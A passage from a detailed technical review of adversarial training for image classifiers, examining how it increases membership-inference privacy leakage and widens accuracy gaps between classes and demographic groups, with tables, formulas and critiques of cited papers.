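Leakage also rose with ε, but even a small ε had a large effect. At ε = 2/255, the inference advantage was 33.08%, more than twice the standard model's, although standard test accuracy was only 1.3 points lower. The robust generalisation gap accounts for only part of this leak. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model classified the perturbed image correctly would have an advantage of 17.79%, about half that of the confidence-threshold attack. Members and non-members must therefore also differ in how confidently the model labels them.

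The fourth experiment varied the network's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit. Song and colleagues liken adversarial training to adding "virtual training points" around every image, which the network has to fit along with the image. They trained networks of different widths and found that the wider ones fitted more of the perturbed training images and leaked more. A fairly narrow network could fit the training set at an ε of 2/255, but fitting it at 8/255 required a network four times as wide.

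### When the model cannot fit its training data

The same reasoning explains why the verified defences did not increase leakage on Fashion-MNIST. The standard model classified all its training images correctly, and the best attack on it was right 57.12% of the time. The models with verified defences classified between 75% and 90% of their training images correctly, and the best attack on any of them was right 52.67% of the time. The model with the duality-based defence classified 75.13% of training images and 74.29% of test images correctly, so an attacker had almost no difference to use.

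Verified defences are harder to fit because they train against an upper bound on the loss, and this bound is usually higher than the loss any permitted change to the input could cause. In effect, the virtual training points extend beyond ε. A wider network may not solve this, because the bound tends to get looser as the network grows. When Song and colleagues widened a face-recognition network trained with interval bounds, robustness and leakage both rose at first and then fell.

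*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, attributes the extra leakage to both empirical and verified defences. That is too broad, since the verified defences made membership inference harder on Fashion-MNIST. They also reduced test accuracy, which for the duality-based model was 18 points below the standard model's.

To check that poor fit was the reason, Song and colleagues gave the duality-based verified defence less data to fit, training a small network on 1,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each class. In the table, verified accuracy is the share of training images for which the bound proves that no permitted change can cause a mistake.

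| ε | Standard accuracy, training | Standard accuracy, test | Verified accuracy, training | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 99.83 | 71.80 | – | 71.50 |
| 0.25/255 | 100 | 73.10 | 99.99 | 76.18 |
| 0.5/255 | 99.98 | 69.29 | 99.97 | 77.36 |
| 0.75/255 | 100 | 65.25 | 99.85 | 78.50 |
| 1/255 | 99.78 | 63.96 | 98.61 | 77.16 |
| 1.25/255 | 98.46 | 61.79 | 95.36 | 75.41 |
| 1.5/255 | 96.33 | 60.97 | 90.19 | 72.69 |

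All six verified models leaked more than the standard model. Leakage peaked at 0.75/255 and then fell as the network became less able to fit the training set, which is what the explanation predicts.

The model with the smallest ε is the most informative because ordinary overfitting can't explain its extra leakage. It was slightly more accurate on test images than the standard model and had a slightly smaller generalisation gap, yet the attack was right 76.18% of the time, compared with 71.50% for the standard model. These values of ε are far below the usual 8/255, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a verified model with useful robustness would leak.

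### Robust overfitting

The length of training probably matters too. Developers often train standard networks for as long as they can, because the error on test images usually keeps falling or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that training this way harms adversarially trained networks.

Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD for 200 passes through the data, with an ε of 8/255. After passes 100 and 150, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by a factor of ten. Robust test error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then climbed to 51.4%, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

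Standard test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% between those two points, so a developer who tracked only standard accuracy would see no reason to stop training.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried. From its lowest point to the end of training, robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On the much larger ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% with an ε of 4/255. Standard error on ImageNet also got much worse, which would have made the problem easier to notice. Robust test error also rose with TRADES, from 45.0% to 50.6% on CIFAR-10.

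Rice and colleagues did not measure membership inference, so the link to privacy has to be inferred from their results. Late training makes the model more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones, which widens the robust generalisation gap that the perturbed-image attack exploits. Song and colleagues' PGD-trained model had probably overfitted in this way, because its robust test accuracy of 46.61% is much closer to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training than to their best figure of 56.8%. If so, stopping training earlier might have prevented some of its leakage.

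A developer who widens a network to make it more robust may also expose more of its training data. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks generally reached a lower robust test error, although they still overfitted. In Song and colleagues' experiments, wider networks also leaked more.

### A theory in which either model can leak more

In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) studied whether a robust model has to leak more than a standard one, using a classification problem simple enough to solve with formulas.

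Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has d features. Each feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and mean μ for class +1 or −μ for class −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight between −γ and γ, adds the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The loss is the negative of the total for class +1 and the total itself for class −1, so it keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer.

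Hayes measures leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on test examples minus the average loss on training examples. With n training examples, the two gaps are:

standard loss gap = dγσ √(2/(πn)) · exp(−nμ²/2σ²)

robust loss gap = dγσ √(2/(πn)) · [exp(−n(ε + μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−n(ε − μ)²/2σ²) − exp(−nμ²/2σ²)]

Both gaps approach zero as the training set grows. Proposition 6 in the paper compares them:

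- If ε is between 0 and μ, the robust loss gap is larger whenever n > (σ²/2με) · log((μ + ε)/(μ − ε)).
- If ε = 2μ, the robust loss gap is smaller for every n.

Suppose μ = σ = 1 and there are four training examples. With ε = 0.5, the threshold for n is log 3, or about 1.1, so four examples are enough to make the robust gap larger than the standard one. Both formulas have the same factor in front, so the comparison depends only on the exponentials. For the standard model, exp(−2) is 0.135. For the robust model, the bracket is 0.011 + 0.607 − 0.135, or 0.482. The robust loss gap is therefore about 3.6 times the standard one. With ε = 2, the second and third terms cancel and leave exp(−18), so the robust gap is almost zero.

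Training chooses each weight based on the average of one feature over the training examples, with the sign flipped for class −1. Standard training makes the weight positive if this average is above zero. The average usually lies near μ, so which examples were in the training set rarely changes the weight. Adversarial training moves the threshold from zero to ε. If ε is less than μ, the threshold is closer to where the average usually falls, so the choice of examples changes the weight more often. At ε = 2μ, the threshold is as far above μ as zero is below it.

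The "almost zero" result depends on a mistake in the formula for the robust weights, which Hayes took from *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020). If a feature's average lies between −ε and ε, the attacker can more than cancel the feature, so the best weight is zero. The proof omits this option, and the formula gives the feature a full weight with the wrong sign. If zero weights are allowed, the bracket becomes half the sum of its first two terms. The robust loss gap is then about 2.3 times the standard gap at ε = 0.5 and half the standard gap at ε = 2. Proposition 6 still holds, with the same threshold for n.

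The correction also shows that a large ε protects privacy in this model because the classifier ignores most of its input. With four training examples and ε = 2, only about 2% of the features keep any weight, and with more data that share falls towards zero. Hayes reports that in experiments with ε = 2μ, test error fell to zero once there were more than two training examples. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because as the training set grows, the corrected weights all become zero and the uncorrected ones all have the wrong sign. The paper's proof that the robust classifier reaches the lowest possible error covers only ε below μ.

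Related work also suggests that classifiers trained with such a large ε are poor. Chen and colleagues found that more data eventually closes the gap in test loss between the robust and standard classifiers when ε is below μ, but widens it when ε is above μ. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that with a strong attacker, more training data makes the robust model itself generalise worse, except perhaps for a brief improvement at the start.

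### Does the exception hold for a realistic ε?

An ε this large can change an example's true class. At ε = 2μ, an attacker could move a typical member of one class to the exact centre of the other, and a classifier that kept its original answer would be wrong. Hayes accepts that "adversarial examples" is a misnomer for such inputs, but says the paper is about how this kind of training affects privacy, whatever the correct label of the altered input.

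Hayes also replies that a large ε is not necessary, citing experiments on CIFAR-10 with the usual ε of 8/255, which is too small to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog. A network of a common design was trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 of various sizes, using standard training, single-step adversarial training or PGD. The attacker used a loss threshold estimated from a separate model.

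With small training sets, the robust models' loss gap was no larger than the standard models', and sometimes smaller. Hayes concludes that robust models trained on 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 images resist membership inference better than standard ones. As the training sets grew, the loss gap and the attack's accuracy fell faster for the standard models, until the robust models clearly leaked more.

Under these formulas, adversarial training narrows the loss gap at every ε if n is below σ²/μ². When each feature's noise is 20 times its signal, that threshold is 400 examples. Single pixels are weak clues to what a photograph shows, so a threshold in the hundreds is plausible, although a neural network does not weigh pixels one by one as this classifier does.

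The experiment is a fairly weak reply to the objection. The paper concludes that the robust models are more resistant, but its results section reports equivalent attack accuracy on robust and standard models for small training sets. Standard models trained on so few images also leak heavily, so they are easy to improve on. In one example with 100 training images, the standard model's losses were close to zero on the training images and averaged 3.7 on the test images. The robust models leaked more at the dataset sizes people normally use.

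### What the theory leaves out

The Gaussian model omits the mechanism that Song and colleagues proposed. In a linear classifier, the worst permitted change to any input raises the loss by the same amount, ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Members are therefore no more stable than non-members, and an attacker gains nothing by perturbing an example first. Hayes's result explains how adversarial training can increase or reduce ordinary overfitting, but not why the robust generalisation gap is so much larger than the ordinary one.

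The formulas also predict the size of a leak poorly. The loss gaps shrink exponentially with n, and with μ = σ they are negligible by 100 examples, but real networks leak even after training on 50,000 images.

Hayes also makes the simplifying assumption that one loss cut-off works equally well for every example, and defends it with tests in which separate cut-offs for each example changed the attack's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But average accuracy hides most of the benefit of separate cut-offs, as the results with LiRA showed. The Gaussian model also draws all its examples from the same two clouds, so it has no counterpart to the unusual photographs that networks memorise most strongly.

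Even in real networks, the generalisation gap does not fully determine how much membership information leaks. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) used LiRA to compare two network designs trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Both had a generalisation gap of 15.6 points, but one leaked less, and the difference was largest at low false-positive rates.

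## Does adversarial training widen accuracy gaps between classes?

Adversarial training tends to widen accuracy gaps between classes as well as increase privacy leakage. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups compared standard and robust image classifiers class by class, and all three found larger gaps in the robust ones. On CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy roughly tripled, but average accuracy also fell, which could account for most of the increase. There is less evidence on gaps between groups of people, and it is mixed.

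### Standard and robust error on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network, a PreAct ResNet-18, once on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and once with PGD adversarial training at an ε of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images each model got wrong. It omits the standard model's robust error, which was 100% for every class.

| Class | Standard error, standard model | Standard error, robust model | Robust error, robust model |
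|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |

In the paper's class-by-class results, adversarial training widened the gap in standard error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images per class, these results amount to about 235 more mistakes on cats, 43 on cars and 29 on ships. The paper reports the robust model's standard error on cats as 32.8% in the text and 33.8% in a later table.

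Cats also gained the least robustness, though every class gained some. Their robust error fell by 17.3 points, from 100% to 82.7%, while that of cars fell by 65.7 points. The resulting 48.4-point gap between the two classes can't be usefully compared with the standard model's gap, because that model misclassified every attacked image.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. On the wider WRN28 network, adversarial training increased the gap in standard error between classes from 8.1 to 21.3 points, and dogs replaced cats as the class with the highest standard error. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the gap grew from 3.4 to 13.6 points. The digit 8 had the highest standard error in both SVHN models, at 6.1% and 19.8%, and the digit 1 had the lowest, at 2.7% and 6.2%.

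When the researchers raised the weight of the TRADES penalty from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, average robust error fell from 57.7% to 49.3%, but standard error (error without an attack) on the worst class rose from 31.2% to 39.1%. A developer who chose between these weights by average robust accuracy would pick 6, despite its higher standard error on the worst class.

They also tried limiting the total (Euclidean) size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and they tested a defence called randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Their charts, which don't give exact figures, show large differences between classes in both cases. With randomized smoothing, errors were again high on cats and dogs and low on cars and ships.

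### The same classes fail across networks and attacks

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) emphasised in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that standard models also have accuracy gaps between classes. They wanted to know how much adversarial training adds to these gaps, and they wrote down their experimental plan before running the main experiments. Their standard CIFAR-10 model averaged 92.9% accuracy, and its weakest class was about 9 points below that average. Their adversarially trained model averaged 78.9%, with its weakest class about 30 points below average.

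Benz and colleagues tested whether the choice of network determines which classes do badly. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. Every pair of standard networks had a similarity above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the training algorithm's settings made even less difference. The exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where two small networks had a similarity of only 0.64.

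Standard and adversarially trained networks also had similar lists on ImageNet, but the adversarially trained network's class accuracies were usually further from the average. Adversarial training therefore seems mostly to exaggerate differences that standard training already produces. The weakest class can still depend on how the images are altered. When Benz and colleagues degraded CIFAR-10 test images with effects such as frost or pixelation, the standard network usually did worst on dogs, but under adversarial attack the same network did worst on cats.

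*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) measured gaps between classes, in percentage points, on six datasets. The only one not yet described, STL-10, has ten classes of photographs similar to CIFAR-10's.

| Dataset | Standard model, unmodified images | Robust model, images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 |
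| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The two columns differ in both the model and the images, so the increase combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of the attack. The same comparison on Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models would show the gap rising from 9.5 to 48.4 points, about twice the rise in the standard gap. Tian and colleagues' figures are good evidence that robust models protect classes unequally, but they overstate how much adversarial training widens the accuracy gap on ordinary images.

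The ImageNet figures need extra caution. With 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each, the highest and lowest class accuracies depend partly on chance. Even the standard model has a gap of 68 points between its best and worst classes.

Tian and colleagues also tested four kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against five attacks. In all 20 combinations, robust accuracy was highest for cars and lowest for cats. Against PGD, the model trained with ordinary adversarial training was 71.6% accurate on cars and 25.3% on cats, and the model trained with TRADES was 80.6% accurate on cars and 29.4% on cats.

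A weak attack makes this gap look smaller than it is. When the researchers replaced a single-step attack with PGD, the ordinary adversarially trained model lost 9.6 points of accuracy on cars but 16.2 on cats. They then designed an attack that exploits this difference between classes. On hard images, robust models tend to spread their confidence more evenly across classes, which makes PGD's gradient a poor guide to how to change the image. The new attack rescales the model's outputs to sharpen the differences in confidence before it computes the gradient.

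Against one of the four defences, this cut average robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy on cars fell by only 7.5 points, but accuracy on cats fell from 34.5% to 17.6%, and on deer from 47.9% to 23.0%. Plain PGD can therefore greatly overstate worst-class robust accuracy, even when it overstates the average by less.

### Does lower average accuracy explain the wider gap?

Xu and colleagues ask whether the gap is wider simply because the robust model has lower average accuracy, since a model that makes more mistakes can have larger differences in error rate between classes.

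The answer depends on what counts as an even increase in error. If every class had lost the same number of percentage points of accuracy, the gap between classes would not have changed, but if every class's error had grown by the same factor, the gap would have grown by that factor too. The last column of the table applies the second benchmark to Xu and colleagues' figures for each class, giving the gap that would have resulted if each class's error had grown by the same factor as the average error.

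| Setting | Average standard error | Measured class gap | Gap under equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.8% → 16.2% | 9.5 → 28.7 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 5.5% → 14.2% | 8.1 → 21.3 | 21.1 |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 4.4% → 11.7% | 3.4 → 13.6 | 9.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap would have widened almost as much if errors had grown by the same factor in every class. In the first row, errors grew slightly more on cars (3.4-fold) than on cats (3.1-fold). Among the other classes, errors on birds grew 3.6-fold, while those on ships and horses less than doubled. On SVHN, the measured gap is well above what equal growth would produce, because errors on the digit 8 grew 3.2-fold and those on the digit 1 only 2.3-fold.

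The objection therefore weakens the claim that adversarial training singles out hard classes, at least on CIFAR-10. But people who rely on the classifier to recognise cats care about how many more cats it gets wrong, and 235 extra mistakes in 1,000 are a much greater loss than 43.

The accuracy gap between classes can shrink considerably while average accuracy barely changes. When Xu and colleagues gave hard classes more weight during adversarial training, error on unperturbed inputs fell from 33.8% to 22.5% for the worst class, while average error rose only from 15.5% to 16.0%. They also built a simplified two-class problem in which adversarial training raises error on the harder class and lowers it on the easier one, so a gap can widen for reasons other than a general loss of accuracy.

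A more direct test would compare the robust model with a standard model of equal average accuracy, for example one trained on fewer images. If the standard model had an equally large class gap, adversarial training would widen the gap only by lowering average accuracy. None of the three groups reports this comparison, so for real images it is still unclear how much adversarial training widens the gap beyond the effect of lower accuracy.

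### Groups of people

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an overview of how safety measures affect one another, lists larger disparities between classes as one way adversarial training harms fairness. Whether adversarial training also widens gaps between groups of people is a separate question.

A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups and still be easier to fool on one of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that labels every point in a small dataset correctly. An attacker who can change each point by up to a fixed amount could push 70% of one group's points across the border between classes, but only 30% of the other's.

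Nanda and colleagues looked for such differences in networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph, using UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled by race and gender. An image's distance from the border is hard to compute in a large network, so they estimated it from the smallest harmful change that two attacks could find. As a check, they used randomized smoothing to estimate how large a change an image could withstand. They regard predicting age from faces as a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate the problem.

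Across all the networks, faces labelled "black" tended to be less robust and faces labelled "Asian" more robust. Gender mattered less. In a simple linear model, the researchers found no robustness gap for women on UTKFace and a minor one on Adience, another face dataset.

As with cats and cars, some groups are easier to attack whichever network a developer chooses. Nanda and colleagues audited networks with standard training, so their results show that a robustness gap between racial groups can exist before anyone applies a defence, but not whether adversarial training would widen or narrow that gap.

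Commercial face-analysis systems can have a similar weakness. *Two-Face* (2021) compares how accurately several of them identify the gender of black and white men and women in celebrity photographs. Accuracy differed by at most 3 points between these groups on the original photographs, but adversarial filters widened the gap in every system. One kind of noise hardly changed overall accuracy but raised the gap to as much as 17.5 points, in Face++. Results for age prediction were mixed. The gaps were at least 10 points on the original photographs, and one altered version reduced a gap by almost 11 points. These tests also measure attacks on existing systems and don't compare standard and adversarial training.

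In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) did compare the two, using US census records instead of images. They trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They withheld each person's sex from the models and used it afterwards to measure gaps between men and women. The attacker could change only numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours.

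The table gives the men's figure minus the women's, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. "Predicted high earners" is the share of each group that the model predicts to earn more than $50,000. "High earners found" is the share of each group's actual high earners that the model identifies.

| Measure | Linear, standard | Linear, robust | Network, standard | Network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
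| Predicted high earners, unmodified | 18.95 | 18.48 | 18.64 | 18.30 |
| Predicted high earners, under attack | 23.85 | 19.18 | 24.22 | 18.89 |
| High earners found, unmodified | 12.21 | 17.32 | 7.99 | 8.74 |
| High earners found, under attack | 13.98 | 16.06 | 6.42 | 9.87 |

Even a perfect classifier would have a gap on the first measure if more men than women in the data earn over $50,000, so this measure does not show an accuracy gap. Adversarial training barely changed the gap on unmodified records and prevented most of the increase under attack.

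The second measure is closer to the accuracy gaps between image classes. On it, the average gap was larger with adversarial training in all four comparisons. The increases ranged from 0.8 to 5.1 points, but the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points and there were only three runs, so this is weak evidence that the model became relatively worse at recognising women with high incomes.

Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can increase unfairness on the same census data. Their measure compares how often the model misses high earners in each group and how often it wrongly predicts that people are high earners. That fits the second measure better than the first. Both findings come from one census dataset, so they provide little evidence about face recognition, where people have voiced most of the concern.

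### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cats and deer were still the most vulnerable classes in CIFAR-10 under both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. The comparison used an 18-layer network and a 100-step PGD attack.

The best current robust models may lose less accuracy on average than those in Xu and colleagues' experiments. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with standard models of the same design. At an ε of 8/255, the directly matched robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unmodified images, compared with a loss of about 10 points for Xu and colleagues' smaller network. If class gaps grow with the average error, they should have shrunk too, but *VanillaBench*'s averages don't show accuracy by class.

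In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 robust models class by class. The models, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences. Most of them date from 2019 to 2021.

The audit calculates a score for each class from the models' confidence values, without attacking the models. For each correctly classified image, it subtracts the model's highest confidence in any other class from its confidence in the correct class, then multiplies the difference by √(π/2), or about 1.25. Misclassified images get a zero. Shah and colleagues use the result as a lower bound on the total change an attacker needs to alter the prediction. Each class's score is the average over its images.

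Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Cars had the highest score in ten models. This agrees with the earlier studies, even though the training methods varied widely and the audit used a different measure of robustness.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally. The table lists four of the CIFAR-10 models by their leaderboard names. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 if all classes have the same score and approaches 1 as inequality grows.

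| Model | Robust accuracy | Average score | Best class | Worst class | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.3% | 0.465 | 0.616 | 0.283 | 0.135 |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.047 | 0.194 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.652 | 0.218 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.2% | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.024 | 0.327 |

Of the 17 models, Wu2020, which was trained with AWP, has the smallest difference in score between its best and worst classes, and Augustin2020 has the largest. Yet the worst class in Augustin2020 has a higher score than the best class in Wu2020. The two models have almost the same robust accuracy against real attacks, so the large difference in their scores must come mainly from their confidence. A model with low confidence has low scores for every class, which leaves little room for a gap.

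The Gini coefficient corrects for this by dividing by the average score, and it reverses the conclusion. Across the 17 models, its rank correlation with the average score is about −0.81, so scores tend to be more equal across classes in models with higher averages. In Engstrom2019, the best class scores almost 11 times as high as the worst, compared with about twice as high in Rebuffi_extra. The five ImageNet models follow the same trend, with Gini coefficients falling from 0.454 in the model with the lowest average score to 0.299 in the one with the highest.

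The audit includes no standard models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training widened the gaps. It does show that a single class can score far below a model's average. Two of the ImageNet models had average scores of 0.280 and 0.360, but each had a class with a score of 0.000.

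## Why do the hard classes lose most?

Adversarial training favours classes that are easy to tell apart from the others, but researchers disagree about what makes a class easy. Xu and colleagues say it depends on how much the examples within a class vary, while later papers cite how rare the class is or how closely it resembles other classes. Most of the theory covers linear classifiers with two classes, and only some of its predictions hold for deep networks.

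### A compact class and a wide class

Xu and colleagues analyse two equally common classes. Each example has d features, and each feature follows a bell curve centred at −η for the easy class and +η for the hard class. The standard deviation is σ for the easy class and Kσ for the hard class, with K > 1. The hard class is hard because its examples are more spread out, so more of them land near the other class.

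The classifier adds up the features and compares the total with a cut-off. The strongest attack lowers every feature of a hard-class example by ε, or raises every feature of an easy-class example by ε. Minimising the robust error is therefore the same as minimising the standard error with the two class centres moved closer together, to −(η − ε) and η − ε.

Suppose there is one feature, with a compact class centred at −3 with standard deviation 1 and a wide class centred at +3 with standard deviation 2. A boundary at −1 is two standard deviations from each centre. If the centres move to −2 and +2, the boundary that is an equal number of standard deviations from each centre moves to −0.67, towards the wide class. The compact class also has a taller bell curve, which moves the best boundary further in the same direction, to −0.78 for the original centres and −0.34 for the closer ones.

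Theorem 1 gives the errors of the best standard classifier, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

easy-class error = Φ(A − K√(A² + q))

hard-class error = Φ(−KA + √(A² + q))

Here A = 2√d · η / ((K² − 1)σ) and q = 2 log K / (K² − 1). The hard class always has the larger error. Theorem 2 gives the errors of the best robust classifier on unmodified examples, for any ε between 0 and η:

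easy-class error = Φ(B − K√(B² + q) − √d · ε/σ)

hard-class error = Φ(−KB + √(B² + q) − √d · ε/(Kσ))

B is the same as A, but with η − ε in place of η. A corollary of the two theorems is that adversarial training lowers the standard error on the easy class and raises it on the hard class.

The table applies these formulas to the one-feature example, with ε = 1.

| Measure | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
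|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| Standard error, compact class | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Standard error, wide class | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Standard error, average | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Robust error, compact class | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Robust error, wide class | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Robust error, average | 9.6% | 8.5% |

A developer who checked only the average standard error would see it rise by less than half a point, but the gap between the classes grows from 1.6 to 4.4 points. If both classes' errors had grown by the same factor as the average, the gap would be only 2.0 points.

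Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the compact class because this lowers the average robust error. The standard classifier's boundary is close to the compact class, so many of that class's examples lie within an attacker's reach. Moving the boundary away more than halves the robust error on that class and raises the wide class's robust error by a smaller amount.

Xu and colleagues saw the same shift when they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on simulated points with two features.

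### When every class gets worse

The corollary does not describe deep networks well. It predicts that the easy class becomes more accurate, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training raised the standard error of all ten classes.

Xu and colleagues therefore extend their model with many weak features, whose centres are less than ε from zero. Each one is a poor predictor of the class alone, but a standard classifier can combine them. A robust classifier ignores them because an attacker can push each one past zero. Both classes then lose accuracy, and the hard class loses more, according to Theorem 3.

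For example, adding 48 weak features with centres at −0.5 and +0.5 to the one-feature example reduces the standard classifier's error rate to 0.07% on the compact class and 0.14% on the wide class. The robust classifier ignores the new features, so its error rates are still 0.4% and 4.7%. Adversarial training now lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on the compact class and 4.6 on the wide class.

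The proof of Theorem 3 compares the numbers inside Φ rather than the probabilities, but the conclusion still follows if all the errors are below 50%.

This version correctly predicts that hard classes lose more percentage points, but it can greatly overstate how unevenly error grows across classes. In the example, the error grows about 33-fold on the wide class and 6-fold on the compact one. On CIFAR-10, errors on cats and cars both grew roughly threefold. On SVHN, however, the error grew by a larger factor on the hardest digit than on the easiest.

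### Rare classes

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, study two classes that have the same spread but are not equally common. If one class is R times as common as the other, the standard errors of the best linear classifier are:

rare-class error = Φ(−m + (log R)/r)

common-class error = Φ(−m − (log R)/r)

Here m measures how well the classifier's weights separate the classes, and r is a measure of the size of those weights. Requiring robustness changes both:

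- **Direction:** the weights point in a direction that separates the classes less well, so m falls and both classes lose accuracy.
- **Size:** the weights shrink, so (log R)/r grows. This raises the error on the rare class and lowers it on the common one.

Hu and colleagues explain the shrinkage by showing that the equation for the robust weights has the same form as the one for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A larger ε acts as a larger penalty.

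The effect can be extreme. In one of their examples, the data have four strong features and 48 weak ones, and one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The standard classifier gets fewer than 0.1% of either class wrong. The robust classifier gets half of the rare class wrong but almost none of the common class.

Every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of images, so this can't be why cats do worse than cars there. With R = 1, log R is zero and both classes have the same error. A gap between equally common classes needs another cause, such as the difference in spread that Xu and colleagues assume.

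The result also depends on the shape of the data. Hu and colleagues replaced the bell curves with Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values much more often. If one class is common enough, the best standard and robust classifiers both assign every example to it, so adversarial training does not change the gap. If the class centres are far enough apart, adversarial training narrows the gap.

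Their experiments used a linear classifier on simulated data and MNIST, and a small two-layer network on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. Adversarial training widened the gap on all three datasets whenever one class was rarer. On the simulated data and MNIST, the effect grew as the imbalance increased. On CIFAR-10, it almost disappeared when one class was 5 or 10 times as common as the other, because the standard network already got nearly every rare-class image wrong.

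Hu and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 behaves more like the Cauchy case, and found that its images are more scattered than MNIST's. Their suspicion is plausible, but they did not test the theory on the deep networks in which other researchers measured class gaps.

### Training with a larger budget

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) studied how the accuracy gap between classes changes with a larger training ε. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with four values of ε and tested each version against a single-step attack at 16/255. The table gives robust accuracy.

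| Training ε | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

As average accuracy rose by 12 points, accuracy fell on cats and deer and rose on horses and ships. The standard deviation between classes grew from about 11 to 20 points. This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training favours easy classes at the expense of hard ones, because the gap widened while average accuracy improved, so a drop in the average can't explain it. It also matches the one-feature example, where robust error rose on the wide class while average robust error fell.

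The attack budget was twice the usual 8/255, and a single-step attack is weak. With PGD, the variance between classes also grew, but average robust accuracy started at only 3.3%, which left little room for classes to differ. The average then rose to 23.9%, so part of the growth in variance may reflect easy classes recovering from near zero.

Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with another model of two bell-curve classes. In their formulas, when the classes have equal spreads, the gap between their robust errors grows with the training ε. This gap can exist only if one class is more common, because two classes with equal spreads and equal frequencies are mirror images and must have the same error. In this case, the explanation is the same imbalance effect that Hu and colleagues describe, and it does not apply to CIFAR-10.

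When the vulnerable class is more spread out, the model is closer to Xu and colleagues' model. Ma and colleagues state that in this case the variance between classes always increases with the training ε, up to the ε of the attack. The one-feature example contradicts this. For an attack with ε = 1, the standard classifier has a robust error of 11.0% on the compact class and 8.3% on the wide one. As the training ε rises from zero, the variance falls until the two errors are equal at about ε = 0.26, then rises as the error on the wide class becomes the larger of the two.

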